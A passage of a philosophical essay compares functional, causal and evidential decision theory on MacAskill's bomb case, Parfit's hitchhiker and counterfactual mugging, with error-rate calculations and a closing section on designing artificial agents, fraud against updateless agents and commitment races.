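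Sjölander doesn't discuss FDT, but FDT would do as well as EDT here if the predictor treated any two theories alike when both recommend one-boxing. Sjölander explicitly assumes this, and the assumption is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by fairness.

The theorem doesn't cover the bomb case either. Suppose somebody forces an agent to take Left. The Left box is almost certainly empty if she would have taken it anyway, but it almost certainly contains a bomb if she would have taken Right. The same act has very different results depending on the theory she follows, so the second assumption fails.

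The policy-maker's measure, average cost, still applies. If everyone follows FDT, the average cost is the chance of a bomb under FDT multiplied by V. If everyone follows CDT, it is the chance of a bomb under CDT multiplied by $100. With MacAskill's predictor, FDT's average cost is far lower, but with a less discerning predictor it might not be. If V is $10 million, FDT does better only if a bomb is more than 100,000 times as likely under CDT as under FDT.

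Under this standard, as under Demski's, we evaluate decision theories from a point before the predictor makes its forecast. A policy-maker who could reach people only after the predictor had planted the bombs should teach them CDT.

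## How error rates and doubt change the verdict

FDT recommends taking Left only if the predictor is reliable enough. MacAskill's predictor fails once in a trillion trillion forecasts, but he could have made it infallible, or right 99% of the time like the predictor in Newcomb's problem. FDT's advice varies across these cases, and one well-known defence of the theory works only if the predictor never fails.

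### A predictor that never fails

If the error rate e is zero, an agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb never sees one. Only an agent who would take Right can face MacAskill's scenario.

In an exchange that MIRI published, Soares says the point of running a decision theory is to make bad futures impossible, and he gives an example without a predictor. An agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she would then need a $1,000 hospital visit. She supposedly knows that she will take the $100 if and only if a ray hits her. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean she had lost $900 overall, so she takes the $1, as the description says she will. A CDT or FDT agent can't be put in this situation, because she would take the $100 without being hit by a ray,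 which contradicts the description.

Soares's correspondent suspects that many problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves. Soares agrees that they contain inconsistent branches, but says that every choice a deterministic agent makes does too, because she considers several acts and can perform only one. He adds that to work out what an agent would do in a situation, a predictor has to imagine her in it, even though the situation may turn out to be contradictory. He writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Levinstein compares this to how game theorists reason about late stages of a game that the players could have reached only by playing irrationally.

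Any positive error rate removes this defence. Someone who takes Left then sees a bomb with probability e, and her situation involves no contradiction. Soares says that a decision may only make a bad outcome very unlikely, but that is a weaker kind of reason. She can ignore how bad an outcome would be if her disposition makes it impossible, but if it is only unlikely, she has to weigh the risk against the $100. FDT recommends Left however terrible the death would be when the predictor is infallible, but when the predictor is fallible, it recommends Right to anyone who dreads the death enough. Under FDT, someone who thinks burning is worse than losing any sum of money should pay the $100 even when e is 10⁻²⁴.

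Some of FDT's other unusual verdicts don't depend on the error rate in this way. In XOR blackmail, a homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if either the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she won't. An EDT agent pays, because paying is evidence that she has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying can't affect whether she has them.

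Soares says the termite letter problem still works if the predictor is right 99% of the time, and probably even 51%. Suppose half of such rumours are true. With a 51% accurate predictor, an EDT agent who has the letter would estimate a 51% chance of termites if she refused and 49% if she paid. The difference is worth $20,000 to her, so she still pays. An FDT agent refuses at every level of accuracy, and refusing loses her no money even when the forecast is wrong. In the bomb case, a wrong forecast kills an agent who takes Left, so FDT's advice must depend on how often the predictor is wrong.

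### The break-even error rate

As the earlier comparison of policies showed, a Left-taker can expect to lose eV and a Right-taker (1 − e)F. These losses are equal when:

eV = (1 − e)F, which gives e\* = F/(F + V)

If she values avoiding this death at $10 million, e\* is 100/10,000,100, or about 1 in 100,000. FDT recommends Left if the predictor errs less often than that and Right if it errs more often.

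| Error rate | Expected cost if disposed to take Left | Expected cost if disposed to take Right | FDT | Guaranteed Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻¹⁷ dollars | Just under $100 | Left | Right |
| 10⁻⁶ | $10 | Just under $100 | Left | Right |
| 10⁻⁴ | $1,000 | $99.99 | Right | Right |
| 1% | $100,000 | $99 | Right | Right |

The error rate makes no difference to Guaranteed Payoffs, CDT or EDT, all of which recommend Right once she sees the bomb.

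With a 99% accurate predictor, all the theories tell her to pay. MacAskill needs a much more accurate predictor for FDT to give a different answer. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, FDT tells the agent to leave the $1,000 behind even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss, because she gives up little for a better chance at $1 million. In the bomb case she risks her life to save $100, so the risk is worth taking only if the predictor is almost perfect.

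The threshold also depends on how much she wants to live. It is about 1 in 10,000 if V is $1 million and about 1 in 100 million if V is $10 billion. At MacAskill's error rate, these differences don't change the verdict.

A slightly more accurate predictor can change FDT's advice from paying $100 to burning to death, which may seem strange. MacAskill makes a related complaint that FDT's verdicts change suddenly as a mere statistical regularity gradually becomes a predictor. A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* answers that good decisions often change suddenly. If one hotel slowly raises its price, a guest should at some point switch to another. At that point, however, the two hotels are about equally good. At e\*, the two policies are equally good by the prior, but an agent who sees the bomb still has to choose between losing $100 and losing her life. The hotel comparison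 therefore answers the complaint only for someone who already accepts that the agent should choose by the prior.

### What the failure rate measures

MacAskill doesn't say which predictions the predictor's failure rate covers. It could be an average over everyone whose choice the predictor has forecast. But the calculation specifically needs the chance that the predictor will forecast Right for an agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb.

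These two rates can be very different. Suppose one person in a million would take Left, and the predictor forecasts Right for everybody without examining anyone. The predictor is wrong only once in a million forecasts, but it is wrong about every Left-taker, so all of them find a bomb. An agent who knew this would take Right under FDT, even though the overall error rate seems low enough for FDT to recommend Left.

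The error rate for Right-takers matters much less. If the predictor were wrong about a tenth of them, their expected cost would fall only from $100 to $90.

An average error rate as low as MacAskill's does limit how often the predictor can be wrong about Left-takers. If they make up a share s of the people in its record, its error rate for them can be at most 10⁻²⁴/s. With one Left-taker in a million people, that limit is 10⁻¹⁸, far below the threshold of 1 in 100,000. The limit exceeds the threshold only if Left-takers are rarer than one in 10¹⁹. Only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so for a record of human choices, this would mean that the predictor had never dealt with a Left-taker.

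It would be hard to judge the predictor's accuracy from its record. When it forecasts Left, it leaves the Left box empty, so nobody learns how the agent would have responded to a bomb. An observer can check only the forecasts of Right, and sees a failure only when someone takes Left and burns. If almost everyone takes Right on seeing a bomb, a predictor that plants one every time will look almost perfect. An agent therefore needs to know something about the predictor's method to trust its forecast about her. MacAskill describes the predictor as using a simulation, which helps because an accurate simulation should work as well for Left-takers as for anyone else.

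*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes some of the ambiguity by stating that the failure rate applies "in this situation". This rate supports FDT's verdict only if it means the chance, before the forecast, that the predictor will be wrong about how she would respond to a visible bomb. Given that she sees a bomb and takes Left, the chance that the predictor was wrong is 100%.

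Some readers confuse these probabilities. One commenter under MacAskill's post argued that the agent should ignore the note, since she can't know whether the predictor was honest, and take Left with odds of a trillion trillion to one in favor of surviving. Another commenter replied that the note doesn't matter, because the boxes could have windows that let her see the bomb. Those odds apply before the prediction is made. Once she sees a live bomb, she has no chance of surviving if she takes Left.

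The agent's own reliability matters too. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the link between an agent and a model of her is weaker if her behaviour is partly random. Suppose she intends to take Left but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing her nerve when she sees the bomb, and the simulated agent has the same chance independently. However good the simulation is, the predictor will then plant a bomb about once in 10,000 times, and the real agent will almost always go through with her plan and burn. With V at $10 million, her plan has an expected cost of about $1,000, so under FDT she would do better to plan on paying. (If whatever makes her lose her nerve also affects the simulation in the same way, she just pays $100 on those occasions.)

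If an agent's lapses are independent of the simulation's, FDT therefore recommends Left only when she is more than 99.999% sure of keeping her nerve. Few people could honestly claim to be that sure when Left means burning to death.

### Doubting the story

An agent might also doubt what she has heard about the predictor. One commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* says it is more likely that she is misinformed about it, and advises her to take Right.

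Let d be the prior probability that the story is false and that there is a live bomb in Left whatever she is disposed to do. Her expected costs are now:

- Disposed to take Left: dV + (1 − d)eV
- Disposed to take Right: dF + (1 − d)(1 − e)F

At MacAskill's error rate, the terms containing e are negligible. Being disposed to take Left costs about dV and being disposed to take Right costs about F, so Left is worse when d is above F/V. With V at $10 million, the threshold is again 1 in 100,000.

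Some false stories don't count towards d. If the bomb is a dud, she can take Left without harm. The dangerous possibilities are those in which her disposition did nothing to keep a live bomb out of the box. For example, a murderer may have invented the predictor to persuade people to blow themselves up, or the predictor may never have run a simulation and just assumed that everyone would take Right.

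A real person could hardly rule out such possibilities with the confidence that FDT requires. She would have to think that, among cases where someone tells a story like this about two boxes, the true stories outnumber the false ones with live bombs by about 100,000 to 1. Nobody has ever met a predictor this accurate, but people do lie, suffer delusions and plant bombs. If someone found these boxes and the note tomorrow, d would be far above the threshold, and under FDT she should pay the $100 rather than risk the bomb.

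### What a Left-taker should believe when she sees the bomb

Even a tiny doubt about the story becomes important if a Left-taker sees a bomb. She would almost never see one if the story were true, but she would certainly see one if somebody had planted it regardless. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the story is false should now be:

d / (d + (1 − d)e)

For a Right-taker, the e in this formula becomes 1 − e, and the result is almost exactly d. She expected to see a bomb if the story was true, so seeing one gives her no reason to doubt it.

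| Prior doubt d | Left-taker's doubt after seeing the bomb | Right-taker's doubt after seeing the bomb | FDT's advice if V is $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1 in 1,000 | Right |
| 1 in a billion | Almost 100% | 1 in a billion | Left |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 99.99% | 10⁻²⁰ | Left |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 50% | 10⁻²⁴ | Left |

A Left-taker should think it more likely that the story is false than that the predictor made a mistake, unless her prior doubt about the story was below 10⁻²⁴.

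This makes FDT's advice harder to accept when her prior doubt is one in a billion. By the prior, taking Left adds an expected cost of one cent and saves about $100, so FDT recommends it. But when she sees the bomb, she becomes almost certain that it would have been there whatever she was disposed to do. She then burns to follow a policy that she believes could never have protected her. Defenders can answer that a one-in-a-billion risk of this was worth taking to save $100, but critics already reject this appeal to the prior.

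As a compromise, the agent might update her beliefs about the story and then apply FDT to the situation she now thinks she is in, but this doesn't give her stable advice. If she is disposed to take Left, she concludes from the bomb that the story is false, so she should take Right. If she is disposed to take Right, seeing the bomb leaves her almost certain that the story is true, so she should take Left. To get a definite answer from FDT, a defender has to judge policies by the prior throughout, including the prior probability that the story is false.

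### Can the case rule out these doubts?

Critics can reply that the agent has no such doubts, because a thought experiment can specify what she believes. Schmied accepts this, although he sympathizes with FDT. In a footnote to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, he says that anyone in such an unlikely real-life situation should rethink their assumptions and seriously wonder whether they had gone crazy. But the problem fixes the agent's beliefs, so he wrote his story as if the possibility didn't occur to her. She does briefly ask whether the bomb is a prank, then reminds herself that the predictor doesn't lie.

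This is a fair reply. If FDT gives bad advice to someone who is certain of the story, it doesn't help that real people would be less certain. But the two sides need her to be certain of different things. MacAskill's principle requires her to know what is in the boxes and what will happen if she takes each one. FDT's advice to take Left also requires her to be almost certain how the bomb came to be there. The predictor died long ago, so she can't examine the predictor as she can the bomb.

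These requirements differ greatly. If V is $10 million, CDT recommends Right if the chance of a live bomb in Left is above 1 in 100,000. FDT also recommends Right if the prior chance that someone would plant a bomb there regardless of her disposition is above 1 in 100,000. An ordinary level of doubt therefore reverses FDT's advice but not CDT's.

Doubt about the story may also affect how much weight to give readers' intuitions. In everyday life, a visible bomb is there whatever anyone is disposed to do, and readers may find it hard to set this experience aside when they consider the case. When they judge that the agent should take Right, they may be thinking of a realistic version of the case, in which FDT also recommends Right. A critic can answer that readers choose Right simply because Left has a bomb in it and Right doesn't. A fairer test of the intuition would use a case in which some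 doubt about the story made no difference to FDT's advice.

### Replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine

Replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine makes such a test possible. A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* proposed the fine out of concern that people judge tiny chances poorly, and would also allow a less accurate predictor. The commenter's example of poor judgment is a button that pays someone $100 but has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning her to death. The commenter expects most people not to press it, even though the risk is negligible.

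The button doesn't fully explain why people object to taking Left. Someone who presses it doesn't know that she will burn, and almost certainly won't, whereas the agent in MacAskill's case can see the bomb. A reader who wants her to take Right therefore needn't be overestimating a small risk. But horror at the outcome could still stop readers from giving any weight to the times her disposition would have saved her $100.

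With the fine, V is only $1,000, so the break-even error rate is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The threshold for d rises to 10%. The predictor no longer needs superhuman accuracy, and the agent can have considerable doubts about the story before FDT's verdict changes.

| Error rate | Expected cost if disposed to take Left | Expected cost if disposed to take Right | FDT | Guaranteed Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
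| 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²¹ dollars | Just under $100 | Left | Right |
| 1% | $10 | $99 | Left | Right |
| 5% | $50 | $95 | Left | Right |
| 10% | $100 | $90 | Right | Right |

Suppose people play this game 1,000 times with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Someone who always takes Left can expect about ten fines, totaling $10,000. Someone who takes Right whenever she sees a fine can expect to pay $100 about 990 times, totaling $99,000. Even so, each time the Left-taker sees a fine, she pays $900 more than she would by taking Right.

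The disagreement between FDT and Guaranteed Payoffs therefore doesn't depend on death or extreme odds. Schmied similarly tells readers who can't imagine risking such a death to substitute something less bad, because his point is only that FDT can make someone choose a worse outcome for no apparent reason.

The smaller stakes weaken MacAskill's claim that FDT's advice here is much more implausible than the worst advice of CDT or EDT. An FDT agent who sees the fine wastes $900, far less than a CDT agent usually gives up in Newcomb's problem, so it is no longer obvious that the FDT agent makes the worse mistake.

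## Parfit's hitchhiker, counterfactual mugging and the bomb compared

Defenders of FDT often answer the bomb case with another in which accepting a guaranteed loss seems sensible. A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that a traveller who pays her rescuer in Parfit's hitchhiker also breaks Guaranteed Payoffs, since she is already safe and would be richer if she kept her money. The commenter concludes that the principle isn't very sound. If so, anyone who would pay the rescuer needs some other reason for refusing Left.

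### A lift out of the desert

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car has broken down in a desert at midnight. He promises the only other driver around a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He can't lie convincingly, so if he would break his promise once home, the driver will notice and leave him in the desert.

In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a ride to town if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't make her pay once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once in town, a CDT agent has nothing more to gain by paying, and an EDT agent already knows that she is safe, so neither would pay. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay,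 and the driver nearly always leaves them to die.

Before the driver decides, the expected results are:

- Disposed to pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Disposed to refuse: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

Paying is the better policy by $979,010. Unlike taking Left, it would still be the better policy if the forecast were right only slightly more than half the time.

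### A payment after tails

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a predictor called Omega, who is always honest. Omega tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin, that the coin landed tails, and that it would like $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay after tails. Before the toss, someone who would refuse can expect to gain nothing. Someone who would pay can expect to gain:

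0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Vaniver's bet on a coin toss had the same structure, but the agent agreed to that bet. In counterfactual mugging, she hears about the game only after losing it, so she had no chance to commit in advance, and she will never meet Omega again. Nesov also specifies that the coin was deterministic, so she can't assume that another version of her in a parallel world received the $10,000.

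Readers disagreed about whether she should pay. One imagined Omega telling her that she would have received $10,000 if a simulation hadn't shown her refusing to pay after tails. This reader thought she would then wish she were someone who pays, and that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y had "better bloody well do X" when Y arises. Another answered that the coin has already landed, and that paying now can't make the $10,000 more likely.

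A third reader doubted that being disposed to pay is an advantage. Suppose another being, No-mega, gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a disposition to pay is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a disposition to refuse is worth p × $10,000. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. Defenders reply that Omega is the one who turned up. An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega for that reason alone, because she ranks policies by the probabilities she had before anyone turned up, but she can still think that Omega was much the likelier of the two. Paying is easier to defend in the traveller's case, because drivers who want their money are far more common than strangers who reward people for cheating drivers. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a reference page on the problem, notes that the driver acts for understandable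 reasons.

### The three cases side by side

| | Hitchhiker | Counterfactual mugging | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT's advice | Pay the driver | Pay Omega | Take Left |
| Certain loss from following it | $1,000 | $100 | Her life, though she saves the $100 fee |
| Chance that someone with this policy would face the loss | 99% | 50% | 1 in a trillion trillion |
| Advantage of the policy beforehand | $979,010 | $4,950 | Just under $100 |
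| Has she gained from having the policy? | Yes, her life | No | No |
| Did she make a promise? | Yes | No | No |

Guaranteed Payoffs rules out FDT's recommendation in all three cases. The traveller knows she is in town, the mugged agent knows the coin landed tails, and the agent in the bomb case knows there is a bomb in Left. Each also knows the payoff of each of her options. FDT recommends accepting the loss each time because that policy had the highest expected payoff under the prior probabilities.

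However, FDT recommends paying Omega only if it is updateless, meaning that the agent still gives weight to heads after learning that the coin landed tails. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* notes that an agent who follows timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, would pay the driver even without being updateless. She would reason that if her algorithm had output "refuse", she would have died in the desert. Similar reasoning supports taking Left, but not paying Omega, because the coin would have landed tails whatever her algorithm had output.

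One principled way to divide the cases is to ask whether the agent's observation depends on her decision. But this puts the bomb in the same group as the hitchhiker, and the critics want to separate them.

### Promises and gratitude

The argument from consistency depends on the premise that the traveller should pay even though she has nothing more to gain. Most people probably think she should pay, but their reasons may be compatible with Guaranteed Payoffs. She promised the driver $1,000, and the driver saved her life. If she would rather lose $1,000 than cheat her rescuer, paying has the highest utility, and Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to pay.

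A reader of Schwarz's blog cited the hitchhiker as a case where the honourable choice is also the one that wins. This makes it hard to tell whether people who say she should pay are thinking of honour or advantage.

Defenders try to separate the two by making the traveller selfish. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* makes both people ideally selfish and the driver Paul Ekman, who has spent his life studying facial expressions. It grants in a footnote that readers would keep their promise out of honesty, but asks whether they would survive without that motive. The question is fair, but few people have met an ideally selfish agent, so intuitions about one are less reliable.

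Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that moral feelings affect people's judgments. They argue that paying the driver is equivalent to leaving the $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. They suggest that the traveller's choice feels different because she would be betraying someone who saved her life, or because dying in the desert is a vivid image. They conclude that people should put little trust in intuitions that are this sensitive to framing.

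But if the cases are alike, the intuition that a selfish traveller should pay is also weaker. A critic can start from the bomb case, where the right choice seems obvious to many people, and infer that the traveller should keep her money.

Two examples from blog comments support the view that promises and gratitude have a large influence. Schwarz worked out one of them with a commenter. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that she paid the full $20 only because she had worked out on Monday that FDT would require him to return the $9, which amused her. Otherwise she would have paid him $10. Under FDT, Fred should return the $9 because he then ends up with $11 instead of $10.

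Like the traveller, Fred has gained from his disposition. But he never promised to return anything, and he earned the $20, so returning the $9 looks foolish. The comparison is imperfect, since Fred gains only $1 overall and may resent that Alice would have underpaid him.

The other example comes from a comment under *Counterfactual Mugging*. A lottery has two tickets left, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out when the sellers call, so your friend Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money, and it loses. Readers who answered thought you should pay him back, and one pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Others said the case differs from Omega's because you have a friendship to maintain and want Bob to do such favours again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to repay him.

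In both examples, people's judgments seem to follow what the characters owe each other more closely than the structure of the bet. Paying seems wrong in Fred's case, which resembles the hitchhiker without the rescue, but right in Bob's case, which resembles the mugging with a friend in place of Omega.

### The traveller's character

MacAskill treats the hitchhiker like other cases where a good disposition leads to an act that leaves the agent worse off. In his view, the right sort of person would pay the driver, but paying is still the wrong act. He can therefore keep Guaranteed Payoffs while agreeing that a traveller should hope to be trustworthy.

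An example from Parfit illustrates this position. Kate is a writer who wants her books to be good more than she wants to be happy. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, and she believes that this is irrational because it is worse for her. But she wouldn't want to lose her ambition, since her work would then bore her, so she thinks the bad periods are worth enduring. The traveller can likewise regard her $1,000 as a small price for being someone whom drivers rescue. An agent looking at the bomb can't defend her disposition this way, because it has brought her nothing so far and is about to kill her.

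Parfit also considers the claim that it can't be irrational to act on a motive if it was rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to get rid of it. He rejects the claim, but even if it were true, it wouldn't show that the traveller is rational to pay. If she is selfish and will never need another lift, she has no reason to stay trustworthy once she reaches town.

Schwarz suggests another way to approve of the outcome without approving of the choice. Someone who binds herself to a plan turns her future self into an automaton that carries it out without deciding anything. A traveller who could do this in the desert would pay in town, but her payment wouldn't be a counterexample to a principle about rational choices. The mugged agent hears about the game too late to bind herself.

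People who think that paying the driver really is rational can still reject FDT's advice about the bomb. Parfit describes a theory on which it is irrational to do what will be worse for oneself, except when keeping a promise. On this theory, the traveller should pay the driver, but the agent in the counterfactual mugging should refuse to pay Omega, and the agent in the bomb case should take Right. Parfit allows that keeping such a promise may be rational, though not merely because it would be useful to believe so. Someone who accepts the theory has given up Guaranteed Payoffs as a universal principle, as the argument from consistency says, but still has no reason to take Left and burn.

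### Waking up in town

The commenter who raised the hitchhiker problem against MacAskill thinks the agent should take Left if the predictor simulated her reading the note, but Right if there was no simulation and she knows the forecast was Right. The commenter compares the agent in the second case to someone who wakes up in the middle of the hitchhiker problem, after the driver has decided to save her.

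Under FDT, whether this person should pay depends on why the driver saved her. Suppose the driver found her unconscious, scanned her brain, and worked out that she would pay on waking. The rescue then depended on her response, so she should pay. She should keep the money if the driver saved her on a whim. The same distinction applies to the bomb, so the absence of a simulation doesn't by itself make Right the correct choice under FDT.

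The traveller with the brain scan is a better test of FDT than the usual hitchhiker because she never promised or planned to pay, and she may not feel very grateful to a driver who would have left her to die if the scan had come out differently. Readers who still think she should pay probably accept something like FDT's reason for paying, while those who think she can keep the money probably thought the original hitchhiker should pay because of the promise.

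Critics can also use the comparison, because a traveller who stayed awake for the drive is in the same financial position when she arrives. The driver has already saved her and can't undo it. If someone who wakes up in town can keep her $1,000, it is hard to see why a selfish traveller should give up hers because she remembers the journey.

### Paying only for benefits received

The traveller is alive because she is someone who pays, whereas the other two agents have gained nothing from their dispositions. One could therefore hold that an agent should carry out a policy that now works against her interests only if having the policy has left her better off overall. This principle resembles Gauthier's revised view. It implies that the traveller should pay the driver, the agent in counterfactual mugging should refuse Omega, and the agent in the bomb case should take Right. Many people would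 be happy with all three verdicts.

But Omega can predict that followers of this principle will refuse to pay after tails, so they never receive the $10,000 after heads. They would also struggle to get insurance from an insurer who couldn't enforce payment and collected premiums only at the end of the year, from customers whose houses hadn't burned down. Those customers would have received nothing from the insurer, so the principle implies that they shouldn't pay. An insurer who could foresee this wouldn't cover them.

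The principle is also unclear about which disposition the agent should consider. One forum commenter proposed a symmetric version of the mugging. However the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays is certain to end up with $9,900, and someone who never pays gets nothing. The agent has benefited from a general disposition to pay Omega, so the principle seems to require her to pay.

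Yet this game consists of two ordinary muggings that share one coin toss, and under the principle she should refuse to pay in each one taken separately. After tails, she could also argue that she has benefited only from her willingness to pay after heads, and that her willingness to pay after tails only costs her $100. The principle gives no definite answer unless its defenders explain how to count dispositions.

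### Odds and stakes

An agent disposed to take Left in the bomb case was almost certain to save $100, while the mugged agent had only an even chance of winning. A principle that excuses a loss whenever the agent had a good chance of gaining would therefore favour taking Left even more strongly than paying Omega, so it can't justify paying Omega but refusing to take Left.

The coin in Nesov's counterfactual mugging was deterministic, so the even odds describe what someone could have known before the toss, not what could have happened. Anyone who pays Omega because of those odds has to accept that this kind of chance is enough to justify paying.

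The remaining difference is that the agent in the bomb case dies. A critic could propose that no one should carry out a policy when doing so would be catastrophic for them. That rule would forbid taking Left, but it wouldn't apply if a $1,000 fine replaced the bomb. With the fine, the agent would lose only $900 by taking Left instead of Right, which is less than the traveller pays the driver. So someone who would pay the driver but avoid the fine must have another reason for treating the two cases differently. Expected utility calculations also already include how bad death is, through V.

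Commenters under *Counterfactual Mugging* also raised the stakes. In one version, Omega would have revealed the secrets of safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, and asks the agent to murder fifteen people if it lands tails. One reply was that an agent who seems to face this choice is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. Another commenter felt much less uncomfortable about the dilemma when imagining a world where everyone knew Omega and Omega always kept its promises. So resistance to high stakes comes partly from doubt about the story and partly from a sense of what other people would accept.

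Intuitions may also be influenced by whether the forecast was correct. Nearly everyone who reaches town pays, as the driver predicted, so paying is normal behaviour. An agent who takes Left has done what the predictor said they wouldn't, and this looks like a rare exception because nearly everyone who sees a bomb takes Right. But "do what was predicted" would be a poor rule for choosing how to act. Under that rule, Schwarz's blackmail victim should pay simply because the blackmailer expected payment, and the agent in the bomb case should take whichever box the predictor had named.

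Counterfactual mugging tests consistency better than Parfit's hitchhiker because it involves no promise, rescue or past benefit. Someone who pays the driver but not Omega may just be keeping her word. Paying Omega, however, means accepting that a gain one never received can justify a certain loss, so someone who does so can't object to taking Left on the ground that it brings the agent nothing.

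## Artificial agents that keep to a policy when disaster is certain

Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT partly with artificial agents in mind. Nobody can simulate a human being well enough to play the predictor in the bomb case, but anyone with a copy of a program can run it on an invented situation and see what it does. Whether to build an agent that would take Left is therefore a practical question for software designers.

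### What should a designer build in?

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that interacting AI agents often run on the same language model. Even models from different companies behave alike, partly because their training data overlap. When two such agents meet, each one's choice is good evidence of the other's. In a comment under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski suggests that a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might more easily infer that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers.

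Most copies are less exact. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether a change in Claude Opus 4.6's algorithm would also be a change in Claude Opus 4.7's, and doubts that there is an answer. This is less of a problem when a predictor runs the same model on the same input, as it could in a software version of the bomb case.

Dai thinks the case against Left is weaker for AI than for humans, because a designer has no reason to give an AI indexically selfish values. An AI that manages a power grid can care about the grid without caring which copy of itself survives. But training may not produce the values a designer wants. One commenter in the same discussion compares a selfish agent to one that pursues its own reward signal. An AI that learned to pursue its own reward signal might care about one particular copy of itself.

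MacAskill expects the answer to "what should we code into an AI?" to be much messier than EDT, CDT or FDT, and to depend on the agent's surroundings and computing power. Some people who take updateless theories seriously have similar doubts. One researcher who studies conflicts between committed agents suspects that no simple algorithm like EDT, CDT or UDT would do well among many different agents who keep learning about each other, and that most humans might do better.

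Bentham's Bulldog separates the question of how to design an agent from the questions of which choices are rational and which dispositions are useful, and says that anyone who only wants to know how to program an AI shouldn't claim to have a better decision theory than the philosophers. If these questions are separate, a designer could consistently think that taking Left is irrational and still build an agent that does it, because the disposition is useful. Someone who accepts FDT could also refuse to build such an agent for fear of giving it a bad prior.

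### When the prior is wrong

An agent that ranks policies by its prior can do badly if the prior is wrong. Suppose a designer has an agent assume that one in a billion stories like the predictor's is false and comes with a live bomb, when the true figure is one in a thousand. If losing the agent would cost $10 million, the expected cost of taking Left is one cent by the agent's prior, but $10,000 in reality. The agent takes Left to save $100, and because it is updateless, it does so even after seeing the bomb.

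An updateless agent can still learn from other events. Suppose it has watched another copy of itself take Left and burn in the same set-up. If the description of the set-up were true, this would happen only once in a trillion trillion games, so nearly all the prior probability of watching it comes from cases where the description is false. The best policy is therefore to take Right after watching a copy burn.

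No amount of evidence helps an agent whose prior excludes the truth. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that an agent can become confidently wrong when none of the models it considers fits the world. This can happen to CDT agents too, but one that is wrong about the predictor will still avoid a bomb it can see.

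Aryal and colleagues test an alternative called infra-Bayesianism. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses, need not assign probabilities to all of them, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. When it learns that some possibility did not happen, it records what that possibility was worth, so that its later choices still fit its original policy. So far their program handles only simple problems, but it chooses the best strategy in Newcomb's problem.

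They don't discuss the bomb case, but the rule is easy to apply to it. Suppose the agent considers the hypothesis that somebody planted a live bomb regardless of the forecast, without assigning a probability to it. In the worst case, a policy of taking Left kills the agent and a policy of taking Right costs it $100, so it takes Right. An agent can therefore plan from the earlier point of view without taking the bomb. But such an agent may turn down good bets because of a remote possibility.

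### Lies about predictions

Someone who wants to destroy an agent that takes Left can plant a bomb and tell the agent a convincing story about a predictor, without having to predict anything.

An easier fraud is to imitate counterfactual mugging. A caller pretends to be Omega, says that the coin landed tails, and asks for $100. Before the coin is tossed, a genuine game has an expected value of $4,950 to an agent that pays, while a fake one costs it $100. If the agent can't tell them apart, paying is the better policy as long as there are fewer than about 50 fraudulent callers for every genuine game.

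But the number of frauds depends on the agent's policy. Anyone can make the call, so once people learn that the agent pays, false claims will soon far outnumber genuine ones. An updateless agent that foresees this will refuse to pay callers it can't check, but one whose designer underestimated the number of liars will keep paying unless its prior lets it learn from earlier frauds.

Kundu and colleagues found that some current models are easily influenced by claims like this. They told each model how similar it was to the other player in a game, and two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the similarity score even when it was random noise.

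### Commitment races

Two agents can also harm each other without deception. *The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post, describes agents that learn about one another while deciding what to commit to. An agent that always does what is best given what it knows will give way to any commitment it learns about. It therefore has an incentive to make its own commitments before it learns about anyone else's. The post compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once.

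Suppose two AI agents are dividing $10 million between their owners. Each can commit to demanding $8 million and to starting a fight that costs each side $20 million if the other refuses. If neither commits, they split the money equally. One agent's payoffs are:

| | The other agent has committed | The other agent hasn't committed |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | −$20 million | $8 million |
| Don't commit | $2 million | $5 million |

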